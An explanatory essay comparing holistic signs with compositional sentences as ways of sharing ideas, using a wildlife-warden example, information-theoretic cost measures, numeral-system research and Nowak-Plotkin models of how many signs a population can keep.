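# Sentences as compact instructions for ideas, compared with a shared vocabulary of concepts

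## Two ways to share an idea: one sign for each, or a sentence

One person can get an idea to another by using a sign they both already have for it, or by giving a sentence that describes it in terms they both know. Suppose two wardens in a wildlife park want to be able to tell each other that the zebra is asleep behind the tree. They can agree beforehand that one long whistle means exactly that. The whistle is quick, and it works as long as both remember what it means, but it can't be used to say that the zebra is awake, or asleep behind the rock. The wardens would have to agree on a new whistle for each of those messages before using it. Or one warden can say "the zebra is asleep behind the tree". Even if the other has never heard that sentence, she can work out what it means from words she already knows and the way English puts them together.

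Philosophers and linguists discuss the second way under the name *compositionality*, and usually trace the discussion to the logician Gottlob Frege in the late nineteenth century. Which way is more efficient depends on what one counts. The whistle is much shorter than the sentence, but with English the wardens don't need to agree on a new signal for every new situation, because a limited stock of words can express an endless supply of ideas.

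### Ideas, primitives and codes

An *idea* here is whatever a speaker wants a listener to end up thinking. It can be a whole situation, like the one with the zebra, or a single *concept*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise again in different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Zebra is a concept in this sense, and so is being asleep.

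A *code* pairs signs with ideas, and its *lexicon* is the stored list of signs and their meanings. The wardens' whistles form a *holistic code*, which has one sign, with no meaningful parts, for each idea. In a *compositional code*, speakers build messages from reusable meaningful parts. Users share a lexicon for the parts and a *composition function*, the rules that determine the meaning of a complex expression from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. A code's *primitives* are the concepts it treats as having no parts, which both sides must therefore already share.

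Which concepts are primitive depends on the code. In the whistle code, the whole idea of the zebra asleep behind the tree is one primitive. Nefdt and Potts's encyclopedia article *Compositionality* (2024) points out that one analysis may treat "sleeps" as a single unit while another splits it into "sleep" and the present tense, and that one can equally well treat "a lot of" as a unit. Dividing a sentence into words doesn't reliably identify its primitives. Linguists call the smallest meaningful units morphemes, and some, such as the plural ending *-s*, are not words. In Kalaallisut, a language of Greenland, the single word *atuartariaqalirpuq* has six morphemes and means "he began to have to study" (*Compositionality in Language*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

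The whistle and the sentence both need prior agreement. A warden who knows no English gets nothing from the sentence, just as a visitor gets nothing from the whistle. Users of a holistic code need only a shared list with an entry for every idea, while users of a compositional code need a smaller list and rules for combining its entries. The two codes should therefore be compared by how much both sides must share before the first message.

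In very small cases, composition doesn't reduce what users have to remember. Take objects that are red or blue and round or square, and messages of two letters, each *a* or *b*. There are four objects, four messages and 256 ways of giving each object a message. For a toy case of this size, *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) counts 8 compositional codes, 16 holistic ones and 232 others, which are ambiguous because at least two objects share a message. There are 8 compositional codes because each is fixed by three choices with two options each: which position carries colour, which letter there means red, and which letter in the other position means round. In the holistic codes, every object has its own message, but at least one of the letters stands for neither colour nor shape. Users of a holistic code have to remember four pairings, one for each object.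 Users of a compositional code also have to remember four, one for each colour and shape, as well as the rule about positions.

The advantage of sentences grows with the number of properties. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, 2026) describes a computer model in which each situation has eight yes-or-no properties, the first perhaps for size and the second for colour. That gives 2⁸ = 256 situations. The first teacher in the model uses arbitrary signals, each for a whole situation. A holistic code like this needs 256 entries to cover every situation, while a compositional code can cover them with 16, two for each property, plus its rules.

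A holistic code would need an enormous number of signs to match the range of a human language. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), consider a mind that has a separate primitive for being the one who loves Mary, another for being the one who hates Sally, and so on. They reckon that it would need about as many primitives as a natural language has sentences. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. But people share only a tiny fraction of those ideas, so a holistic code need not cover them all. Two wardens who only ever report three things may well do best with three whistles.

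### The principle of compositionality

A common statement of the principle comes from the linguist Barbara Partee. What a compound expression means is "a function of the meanings of its parts", and also of "the way they are syntactically combined". Richard Montague, a logician, gave this a mathematical form in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets it out as follows. Write m(e) for the meaning of an expression e, and let F be a rule of grammar that joins the expressions e₁, …, eₖ into a longer one. Meaning is compositional for that rule if there is a function G such that, whenever F applies,

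m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

In the zebra sentence, F joins "the zebra" to "is asleep behind the tree". G takes the two meanings, a certain animal and the property of being asleep behind a certain tree, and returns the idea that the animal has the property. G is the part of the composition function that belongs to this rule. Its only inputs are meanings, so the sound of the words, the speaker's intentions and the earlier conversation can affect the idea it returns only by changing what some part means, as they do with a word like "she".

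Read literally, the principle demands very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an altered French in which "le chien aboie" still means that the dog barks, but "le chat aboie" means that the cat dances and "le chat pue" that the skunk eats. The shared words contribute nothing recognisable from one sentence to the next. Yet the list of the three sentences with their meanings is itself a function from the parts and their arrangement to the meaning of the whole. Any code with no synonyms and one meaning for each expression satisfies the principle in this way. Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that one can make practically any assignment of meanings compositional by changing the grammar, and Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 how to do it by changing the meanings of the parts. The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* quotes Partee on the principle's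 "extreme theory-dependence".

This matters for comparing codes because, if G can be any table, speaker and listener may have to share one with a row for every sentence, which amounts to a phrase book. Partee's wording doesn't guarantee the two things a useful compositional code needs, which are parts that contribute much the same thing wherever they occur and a composition function short enough for people to learn and apply to new combinations.

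English uses both methods. "Pull strings", meaning to use one's influence, looks like a holistic sign made of two words, but Nefdt and Potts observe that people also say "pull legal strings", where "legal" modifies part of the idiom in the ordinary way. "Better late than never" can be analysed compositionally, though speakers may well just remember it whole. Construction grammarians think that half-fixed patterns such as "X takes Y for granted" are so common that they might form the core of language, with full compositionality at the edge.

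### New sentences and rearranged sentences

Productivity and systematicity are often discussed alongside compositionality, but they are abilities of the people or machines that use a code, whereas compositionality is a property of the code itself.

*Productivity* is the ability to understand complex expressions that one has never met before. Few people have come across "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television", but any speaker of English understands it. A new simple expression, such as the word "lugubrious", has to be explained, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The argument from productivity requires only that there are far too many sentences for anyone to have memorised, although writers on the subject often add that people can understand infinitely many.

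*Systematicity* is a link between abilities. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. Because each entry can be learned without the others, this learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have this kind of gap with sentences, but they do with vocabulary, since they can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". So even users of a compositional code have to learn its vocabulary one item at a time.

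Systematicity also comes in degrees. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) draws on Robert Hadley's 1994 hierarchy, which ranks systems by how freely they can recombine terms. Researchers can test for systematicity separately. *CompoST* (2025), a benchmark for how language models interpret questions, takes its definitions of both abilities from the philosopher Zoltán Szabó but tests only systematicity.

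Another advantage of a compositional code is that a listener who knows only some of the parts still gets some of the information, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) points out. A warden who has never heard the word "zebra" still learns from the sentence that something is asleep behind the tree, but if she has forgotten what the long whistle means, it tells her nothing about the animals.

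The usual argument for compositionality is that people understand new and rearranged sentences, and the best explanation is that the meanings of these sentences depend on parts and rules people already know. (The claim that compositionality also makes a language easier to learn is separate.) This is a good argument but not a proof. The pattern has exceptions, since a person can know what "natural disaster" and "wine selection" mean without knowing what "natural selection" means. It is also unclear whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" thereby understands "within a watch". Listeners also know who is speaking and what is going on around them, and they could be using that as well as words and grammar.

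Language models raise a new objection. They process and produce sentences that do not occur in their training text. If they do so without anything like a compositional semantics, then productivity and systematicity are poor evidence for compositionality in people too. Nefdt and Potts, however, think that models seem, at least in some cases, to arrive at partial compositional analyses just from training on text.

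This reopens an older dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended their argument from language to thought. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must have the same parts. They concluded that the general structure of the mind cannot be a neural network of the kind then under discussion, because the representations in such networks did not have the right sort of parts. Opinion was still divided in 2025. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds that the gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever before, and adds that people are also imperfect at recombining by rule. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that there is "still no human-like systematic compositionality" in neural networks. Tests of behaviour alone are unlikely to end the dispute, because the original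 claim was about representations, as *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses, so researchers also need to examine the representations inside the networks.

### Why the question arises for language models

*Interpretability* is the attempt to understand what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does by studying more than its outputs. A language model takes in text and puts out text, but in between it computes with numbers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. A *feature* is a property that a network represents, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge, and researchers often take each feature to be one direction in the space of activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use "feature"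 both for the property and for whatever represents it inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things called features.

Interpreting a model means finding out what its activations stand for and explaining that in terms people understand. Both steps involve a choice between a sign for each idea and a sentence. A network might have a separate feature for every idea it can represent, or it might build its representation of a fact from representations of objects and properties. Williams and colleagues say that how simple representations combine into complex ones still needs research, while sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool, describe activations in terms of a long learned list of features. To explain a finding, a researcher can coin a name for it or describe it in existing words,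 but either may fail. Barez and colleagues allow that some of a model's concepts may have no natural human description. Even a label that seems to fit can mislead. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that being able to name a feature does not show that it is a concept people use in their own reasoning, or that the name captures what the feature does in the model's computation.

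## What "compact" means: message length and shared vocabulary

People who call a code efficient or compact may mean that it keeps any of four things small. *Message length* is what the speaker has to send each time, in words or in bits. *Shared vocabulary* is what both sides have to learn or store before the first message. The third is the effort of producing and understanding a message, which can vary between messages of the same length. The fourth is error, when the listener gets the wrong idea or only roughly the right one.

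Linguists usually measure compactness by message length. In *How Efficiency Shapes Human Language*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2019) call a code efficient if people can communicate successfully with it using the least effort on average, and researchers typically measure that effort by the length of the messages. They separately discuss how hard a language is to learn, under complexity. A gigantic phrase book could therefore be perfectly efficient, because this definition leaves out the effort of learning it.

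Effort depends on word order as well as length. "She threw the letter that had come that morning out" has the same words as "She threw out the letter that had come that morning", but it is harder to follow because "threw" and "out" are so far apart. A stranger order can make a phrase impossible to understand, as in Saarland University's (2025) example "green five the cars". Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, connect this kind of effort with composition. They measure how much information the earlier part of a stream of signals carries about the later part, and find in simulations that codes that keep this quantity low break messages into roughly independent groups of features. This argument for sentences would still apply if people could memorise any number of signs without effort.

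Reducing one of the four burdens can increase another. A speaker would do the least work by using one signal for everything, but that signal would tell the listener nothing. *Phase transitions in least-effort communications* (Polani, 2010) examines a model of the balance between the speaker's effort and the listener's. *Human languages trade off complexity against efficiency* (Koplenig, Wolfer and colleagues, 2025) found that texts tend to be shorter in languages where the next symbol is harder to predict. Speakers can also reduce errors by making messages longer. If every string of bits is a valid message, a single wrong bit turns one message into another and the listener can't tell, so engineers add extra bits as a check. Gibson and colleagues suggest that grammatical gender may provide a similar check, though they consider it speculative that genders exist for this reason.

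### The two-part cost

One can count both message length and shared vocabulary cost in *bits*. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so k bits distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, and picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. Write C for a code, including its lexicon and its composition function, and m₁, …, mₙ for all the messages that its users will ever send. Then

two-part cost = L(C) + L(m₁ | C) + … + L(mₙ | C),

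where L(C) is the number of bits needed to write the code down and L(mᵢ | C) is the length of the i-th message for someone who already has the code. This way of counting comes from the *minimum description length* principle in statistics, which favours the theory that gives the shortest total for the theory itself plus the data described with its help.

The first term is easy to forget because Claude Shannon's 1948 formulation of information theory counts only the bits sent after the two sides have agreed on a code (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

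Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, use a more detailed version. They want to know how compositional a set of representations is, for example the activations of a neural network in response to many images. They imagine describing each activation with a "sentence" of discrete symbols, in whatever private language gives the shortest total description, and add up four quantities:

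K(Z) = K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f).

Here Z is the set of representations and W is the set of sentences. K(p) is the complexity of the language p, meaning the probabilities of its sentences, and K(W | p) is the length of the sentences in that language. K(f) is the complexity of the semantics f, which turns sentences into representations, and K(Z | W, f) is the number of bits needed to correct f's errors. The first and third terms measure shared vocabulary, the second measures message length and the last measures error, but no term measures processing effort.

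Elmoznino and colleagues then define compositionality as the whole sum divided by its last two terms. The ratio is high when the representations are varied but a simple semantics reproduces them accurately from the sentences.

### One hundred objects and one hundred actions

Suppose that the wardens want to report on 100 objects, each of which may be doing any one of 100 actions, and that all 10,000 pairings are equally likely. In a holistic code, each message has to single out one of 10,000 signs, which takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. In a code with nouns and verbs, the noun takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits and so does the verb, which makes 13.3 bits again. (If the wardens can only use whole bits, both codes take 14.)

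So composition doesn't make messages any shorter here. The wardens' long whistle could be much quicker than the English sentence about the zebra because they had hardly any other whistles to confuse it with. With 10,000 whistles, most would have to be long, or so alike that a listener would often mix them up.

The noun-verb code saves bits in its lexicon, which has 200 entries, compared with 10,000 in the holistic code. If each entry takes a bits and the rule for joining a noun to a verb takes r bits, the two-part length of n messages is 10,000a + 13.3n for the holistic code and 200a + r + 13.3n for the noun-verb code. The difference is 9,800a − r, however many messages the wardens send. Treating all entries as equally long probably understates the length of the holistic code, since each of its entries has to specify both an object and an action.

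The size of the lexicon can matter a great deal when memory is limited. *Modeling Coevolution between Language and Memory Capacity during Language Origin* simulated speakers who started with shared holistic rules and room in memory for 20 or 30 rules, although there were at least 64 whole situations to talk about. A capacity of about 40 was enough, because most of the rules the speakers came to share stood for a single action or participant.

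Now suppose that only 100 of the pairings ever occur, so that each object goes with a single action and each action with a single object. The zebra only sleeps, the lion only hunts, and so on. The holistic code now needs 100 entries, and each message takes 6.64 bits. If the wardens keep using a noun and a verb, and each word takes as many bits as before, they need twice as many entries as the holistic code and their messages are twice as long.

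| Pairings that occur | Code | Lexicon entries | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | Holistic | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| All 10,000 | Noun and verb | 200, plus a rule | 13.3 |
| Only 100 | Holistic | 100 | 6.64 |
| Only 100 | Noun and verb | 200, plus a rule | 13.3 |

The table illustrates a general fact about *entropy*, written H, the average number of bits an ideal code needs per message. For an object X and an action Y, H(X, Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y), with equality only if X and Y are independent. When every object has its own action, the left side is 6.64 bits and the right side is 13.3. The wardens could save the extra bits by leaving out the verb, since "zebra" is enough for a listener who knows that zebras only sleep. But the listener then has to remember all 100 pairings, and "zebra" has become a holistic sign for a sleeping zebra.

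Most real cases lie in between. Some pairings never occur and others occur often, and an ideal code gives an idea with probability p a sign of about log₂(1/p) bits. If half of all reports were about the sleeping zebra, that report should take one bit. Whether the shorter sign is worth another lexicon entry depends on how often the wardens will use it. Similarly, the value of a grammar depends on how many different ideas they need to share.

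### Rules also have a cost

Research on numerals shows that counting entries and message length is still not enough. Full counting systems are equally accurate, since speakers can name any number exactly, but they can differ in how many numbers have their own word. Denić and Szymanik (2024), in *Recursive Numeral Systems Optimize the Trade-off Between Lexicon Size and Average Morphosyntactic Complexity*, compared 128 languages on the number of these basic words and the average number of parts in a numeral. Mandarin speakers express 43 as "four ten three", which has five parts when the unspoken multiplication and addition are included. A language with a separate word for every number up to 99 would have the shortest possible numerals but would need 99 words. They found that real languages come close to the best available trade-off between the number of basic words and the length of numerals.

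But some very strange artificial systems do just as well. In one of them, 18 is 25 − 7, 20 is 5 × 4, 21 is 3 × 7 and 24 is 6 × 4. Prasertsom, Silvi and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive numeral systems are highly regular and easy to process*, object that the earlier measures don't account for this irregularity. A learner would have to remember how to build each numeral almost case by case, while a learner of Karo Batak, a language of Sumatra, needs only a rule for single digits and a rule for tens and units.

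Prasertsom and colleagues therefore measure the rules in bits, by the size of the smallest *finite automaton* (a simple machine with a fixed set of states) that generates all the numerals from 1 to 99 and nothing else. They also count the choices a speaker makes in moving through it. "Two ten" for 20 in Karo Batak takes about 5.2 bits, with log₂ 9 bits to choose the digit and two more to settle where the numeral ends. The word for ten adds no bits because nothing else can come at that point. None of 10,000 randomly generated systems was both more regular and easier to process than the natural ones.

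A few number systems from earlier research appeared to beat the natural ones. They use only very small digits and multipliers, so 46 is expressed as (((2 × 2 + 1) × 2 + 1) × 2 + 1) × 2. They score well because the calculation assumes that people's need for a number falls with the square of that number, so clumsy names for large numbers barely affect the score. It is hard to say whether a code is compact without assuming something about what people will use it for.

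This also helps with the problem that Partee's principle allows the composition function to be a phrase book, which lists the meaning of every sentence separately. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, proposes defining a compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle, so that the size of the function counts. Elmoznino and colleagues work out how much the sizes can differ. With a lexicon of V words and sentences of M words, a table that lists every sentence has Vᴹ rows, while a semantics that gives each word its own contribution and joins the contributions in a fixed way grows only with V. For 20-word sentences and a lexicon of 10,000 words, that is 10⁸⁰ rows against 10,000 entries. In tests on artificial data, their measure rose with vocabulary size at first and then fell, because when the lexicon is very large and sentences are short,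 most of the variety comes from the words and little from combining them.

### How many ideas a sentence can pick out

The figure of 10⁸⁰ also limits what sentences can convey. A lexicon of 10,000 words gives 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, so a 20-word sentence can pick out at most one of 10⁸⁰ ideas, which is about 266 bits. The true limit is lower because most strings of words aren't sentences. George Miller estimated that there is one well-formed 20-word sentence for each second of the universe's history, which would put the limit below 60 bits. No composition function can exceed this limit, because it returns one idea for each sentence.

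If the listener ends up knowing more than that, the rest must have come from what she already knew. Gibson and colleagues use the example of Paul Revere, who in 1775 needed to signal which of two routes the British were taking. One or two lanterns in a church tower were enough, so the signal carried one bit. Its recipients learned something very important from it only because they had already agreed on what each signal meant. Grünwald and Vitányi make the general point that if a source only ever sends one of two messages, each carries at most one bit, however complex the messages are.

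Ordinary sentences also depend on the listener's knowledge. Someone who says "The zebra is asleep behind the tree" relies on the listener to know what zebras look like and which tree is meant. Gibson and colleagues argue that ambiguity is useful because it lets people speak more briefly by leaving out what the context supplies. Legal contracts and computer programs, which are meant to work without such help, tend to be wordy.

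Most possible ideas therefore have no short description. If a map of the park is divided into 1,000 squares, each with or without an animal, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements. At most 10⁸⁰ of them, fewer than one in 10²²⁰, can have their own 20-word description. Better words wouldn't help, because a different vocabulary of the same size would only give short descriptions to a different tiny minority.

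Some arrangements do have short descriptions. "Only the squares along the river are occupied" specifies all 1,000 squares in eight words. This works because the arrangement has a pattern, and because both wardens have the concept of a river and know where theirs runs. Sentences work well because the ideas people want to share mostly have this kind of structure. People rarely need to report a typical arrangement, which has no such pattern, and a map would do that better than a sentence.

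### What happens when the primitives change

*Kolmogorov complexity* gives a precise meaning to the structure in a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. The first million binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program can compute them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a list of the results. Unlike entropy, this measure doesn't require knowing how likely the object was. Its main practical drawback is that no program can compute it for every object, so researchers have to use estimates.

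Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. The digits of π have a shorter program in a language with a built-in command for π than in one without. The *invariance theorem*, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that an object's shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most c, whatever the object is.

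The proof starts with the shortest Java program that prints some object. To get a LISP program that prints the same object, one can write a LISP program that translates Java into LISP and attach the Java program to it. The result is longer than the original only by the length of the translator, plus a little to mark where one part ends. The translator is the same for every object, so its length is a constant. The same argument works in the other direction. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) likewise treats the constant as the length of a LISP program that interprets the other language.

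Changing a code's primitives changes the length of any description by at most the length of a dictionary that defines one set of primitives in terms of the other, provided such a dictionary can exist. The three whistles of a small holistic code can't be combined to define anything, even though every whistle can be defined in English.

Mathematicians often ignore the constant because it stops mattering as descriptions get longer, but with short messages it can be larger than everything else. Suppose a warden wants to use the holistic code, in which each of the 100 pairings needs 6.64 bits, with a listener who knows only the nouns and verbs. He first has to define 100 signs for her at about 13.3 bits each, or some 1,330 bits in all. That hardly matters next to a million-bit file, but it is 200 times the length of one message in the new code, so a warden with just one thing to report should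 use the noun and the verb.

The theorem's constant also easily allows two codes to differ on which of two everyday ideas is simpler. One code could use a single bit for "the zebra is asleep" and a long description for "the lion is hunting", and another could do the reverse. So when an idea takes only a few words to express, this may reflect the speakers' choice of primitives more than anything about the idea.

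In effect, the constant is the length of the shared vocabulary when a sender includes it in the message. The two-part length includes it once, so its share of the total shrinks as the number of messages grows. Kolmogorov complexity and entropy are linked in a similar way. Grünwald and Vitányi show that if a source sends messages according to a computable probability distribution, their average Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. Apart from this constant, the extra bits are at most the number needed to tell the receiver how likely each message is.

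### Efficiency in human languages, and what remains open

There is good evidence that pressure for efficiency has shaped human languages. Frequent words tend to be short, as the linguist George Zipf observed, but Gibson and colleagues report that a word's predictability in context is a better guide to its length than its frequency is. Speakers are more likely to choose "chimp" over "chimpanzee" when context makes the word predictable.

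Vocabularies also seem to balance usefulness against complexity. Swedish has a separate word for each of the four grandparents, while English has only two words, so Swedish speakers can be more precise but have more to learn. Gibson and colleagues describe a study of kinship terms in which the world's languages were all near the best possible trade-off, where a system can't become more informative without becoming more complex.

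Researchers have since stated this trade-off in terms of information alone. In the approach summarised by *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), a vocabulary's complexity is how much information its words carry about what the speaker means, and its success is how much they carry about the world. However, *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) points out that this model treats each word form as indivisible. Measured complexity falls when two meanings share one word, but not when two words share a meaningful part, such as an ending. This leading measure therefore leaves out the reuse of parts that makes a compositional vocabulary compact.

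Gibson and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. Information theory applies to messages regardless of their meaning. It can't tell a speaker which concepts the listener has, and every calculation in the wardens' example took that as given. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure the complexity of a language. They can measure the length of its description in another language, but the result depends on which language they choose for the description. The effect of that choice is limited, but it may still be large.

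Showing that a sentence is the most efficient way to express an idea requires comparing it with everything else the speaker could have said, and no general method exists for producing those alternatives. People also avoid taboo words, even short and clear ones, and it is uncertain whether a theory of efficiency should cover that.

They also ask how far the structure of a language affects what its speakers want to say. In the 100-by-100 example, the pairings were fixed in advance, and the better code depended on how many there were. But wardens who have nouns and verbs may start to report things that nobody would have thought to assign a whistle to. Their records would then contain far more than 100 different ideas, and sentences would look like the obvious choice, partly because the wardens were already using them.

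## The argument from limited learning, and where it fails

So far the wardens have paid for storing a vocabulary but have acquired it for nothing. Real speakers have to learn their signs from other people, and they hear only so much in a lifetime. The best-known argument for compositional codes starts from this limit:

1. A learner meets only finitely many examples of people using a code.
2. The ideas worth communicating outnumber those examples.
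3. These ideas share parts. Zebras turn up in many situations, and so does being asleep.
4. Someone who has learned signs for the parts, and a rule for joining them, can express and understand combinations that nobody has taught her.

Therefore a code of reusable parts can express ideas that no learnable list of signs could cover.

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what a particular group of speakers needs to say, and they can be false. For example, two wardens who only ever report three things will hear all three many times. Premise 4 is safe, but it doesn't rule out another kind of code that would work just as well.

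Frege gave the idea behind premise 4 in his essay *Compound Thoughts* (1923). He noted that a few syllables can express a thought nobody has had before, and that a hearer will still understand it. He thought this possible only because the parts of a sentence correspond to parts of the thought. In *Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages* (1965), the philosopher Donald Davidson made this point into a test for theories of language. If a language had infinitely many primitives, a person would have to learn each one separately and would never finish, so a learnable language must have a finite number. Davidson used the test against other philosophers' theories. For instance, some had treated every quotation as a name with no parts. Since people can quote infinitely many things, this would make English unlearnable.

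Frege's version of the argument needs only that people can understand new sentences, while Davidson's needs that they can understand infinitely many. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, distinguishes three features of human language that guarantee new expressions. First, people learn words rather than inherit them, so a person can know "bad dancer" and "mopper" without having heard "bad mopper". Second, speakers can coin words. If someone invents the occupation of "grimmer", listeners know at once what a bad grimmer would be. Third, some rules apply to their own output. However many "great"s a person has heard in front of "grandmother", they can understand the phrase with one more. In all three cases, people can't have memorised the meaning of the new phrase.

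Familiar phrases are weaker evidence because people may have memorised them. Klinedinst allows that a person could store a thousand phrases like "bad dancer" as separate units, though this would waste storage, and that language learners may rely on memorised phrases while they work out the rules.

### A rule for meanings need not be compositional

A finite learner of an unlimited language needs a finite procedure for working out what any sentence means. This means the function from sentences to meanings has to be *computable*, but it doesn't have to be compositional.

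Suppose the wardens speak English with one extra rule: a sentence with an even number of letters means what it usually means, and a sentence with an odd number means the opposite. "The zebra is behind the stone" has 24 letters, so it means the zebra is there. "The zebra is behind the rock" has 23, so it means the zebra is somewhere else. If "rock" and "stone" mean the same thing, the meaning of a sentence no longer depends only on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Yet anyone who speaks English could learn this code in a few minutes and understand any number of new sentences in it.

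The philosopher Peter Pagin accepts that productivity supports only computability. In *Communication and the Complexity of Semantics* (2012), he argues instead that a compositional code is desirable because listeners have to keep up with speakers. A procedure that takes a week to give the right meaning is useless in conversation. Pagin argues that a compositional semantics with suitably simple composition functions keeps the number of steps in interpretation close to the minimum. A listener looks up each word and performs one operation each time two expressions join. A 20-word sentence whose parts join in pairs therefore takes 20 look-ups and 19 operations, and a sentence twice as long takes about twice the work. A code that is merely computable could require the listener to work through every shorter sentence first, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁷⁶ strings of 19 words alone.

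This argument is better than the one from productivity, but it doesn't single out compositional codes either. English with the letter-counting rule takes only a little more work to interpret than ordinary English. A compositional code can also be hard to interpret, because its composition function could be very slow to compute. Pagin's argument depends mostly on the requirement that the function be simple. The same requirement kept the shared vocabulary small in the comparison of codes by length.

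### How many signs a population can keep

*The evolution of syntactic communication* (Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen, 2000) proposes a model that gives a figure for how many ideas are too many for a list, which the argument so far does not. *Major Transitions in Language Evolution* (Plotkin and Nowak, 2001) sets out the model's equations. In the model, words spread rather like infections. People are born knowing none, learn them from others, and eventually die.

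Let b be the number of word-learning events in a person's lifetime, q the probability of memorising a word at one such event, and φ the word's share of all the words people use. Then

R = bqφ

is the number of people who will learn the word from one person who knows it, as long as almost nobody else does. If x is the fraction of the population that knows the word, and time runs in lifetimes,

dx/dt = −x + Rx(1 − x).

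The first term is the loss through death, and the second is the gain when people who know the word meet people who don't. The word dies out if R is below 1, and if R is above 1, the fraction of people who know it settles at 1 − 1/R.

This limits the size of the lexicon. The rarest of n words can't make up more than 1/n of what people say, so its R is at most bq/n, and it survives only if n is less than bq. With b = 5,000 and q = 0.1, the population can keep at most 500 signs. If each sign stands for a whole event, people can talk about at most 500 events.

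Even 500 overstates the number of usable signs, because hardly anyone knows a sign whose R is barely above 1. With 250 equally common signs, R is 2, so half the population knows any given sign and only a quarter of pairs can use it with each other. Two people share an average of n(1 − n/500)² signs, where n is the number in circulation. This average peaks at about 74 when n is about 167, and adding more signs beyond that reduces what people can communicate about.

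Noise imposes another limit, which would apply even to people with perfect memories. Plotkin and Nowak consider signals spread along a line, like whistles of different pitch, where listeners confuse nearby signals more often than distant ones. They measure the value of the code by adding up the probabilities that the listener gets each signal right. If the similarity of two signals at distance d is e^(−αd), and the line has length 1, this sum never exceeds 1 + α/2, however many signals people use. With α = 10, a thousand whistles have no more value by this measure than six that listeners never confuse. When some messages matter more than others, it can be best to have signals for only the few most valuable. Vervet monkeys, whose best-studied calls are for leopards, eagles and snakes, have a small repertoire of this kind.

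Stringing sounds together removes this *error limit*. A theorem of Shannon's shows that the number of distinguishable words can grow exponentially with word length while the chance of confusing them shrinks exponentially. But a code whose words are long strings of meaningless sounds can still be holistic, with one word for each event, and its users still face the limit on learning.

### When grammar pays

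The same people could instead describe each event with a noun for the object and a verb for the action. Plotkin and Nowak assume that each learning event teaches either a noun or a verb, so each kind gets half of the b events. They also assume that a noun or verb is slightly harder to memorise than a sign for a whole event, because the learner has to remember what kind of word it is as well as what it means. The new probability of memorising is q_s. By the same reasoning as before, at most bq_s/2 nouns and bq_s/2 verbs survive. These bq_s words can form up to (bq_s)²/4 sentences.

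With q_s = 0.08, the population can keep 200 nouns and 200 verbs. These 400 words are fewer than the 500 signs it could have had, but they can form 40,000 sentences. This is eight times the number of learning events in anyone's life, so most of these sentences must be new to any given listener.

Many of the 40,000 may be useless, though. Suppose there are n objects and n actions, and only a fraction p of the n² pairings are *relevant*, meaning that people gain something by communicating about them. If the relevant pairings are all equally common, one can compare the two codes by counting the people who can't use each.

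A sign for a whole event has R = bq/(pn²), so the fraction who don't know it is 1/R = pn²/(bq). A noun has R = bq_s/(2n), so 2n/(bq_s) of the population don't know it, and the same goes for a verb. Adding these gives 4n/(bq_s), but that counts people who know neither word twice. When most people know most words, the model's equations put this group at about n/(bq_s). So about 3n/(bq_s) are missing at least one of the two words, and grammar does better if

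3n/(bq_s) < pn²/(bq), which means n > 3q/(p·q_s).

This agrees with the paper. For n objects and m actions, Plotkin and Nowak give the condition

(m²n + mn²)/(m² + mn + n²) > 2q/(p·q_s),

and setting m = n turns the left side into 2n/3. The general condition also follows from their equilibrium formulas if one keeps only terms of the first order in 1/R.

The product pn is the number of relevant events in which a given noun or verb occurs. Grammar has the advantage when pn exceeds 3q/q_s. This threshold is 3 if nouns and verbs are as easy to memorise as signs, and 3.75 with the numbers used here. With the latter value and p = 0.05, n must exceed 75.

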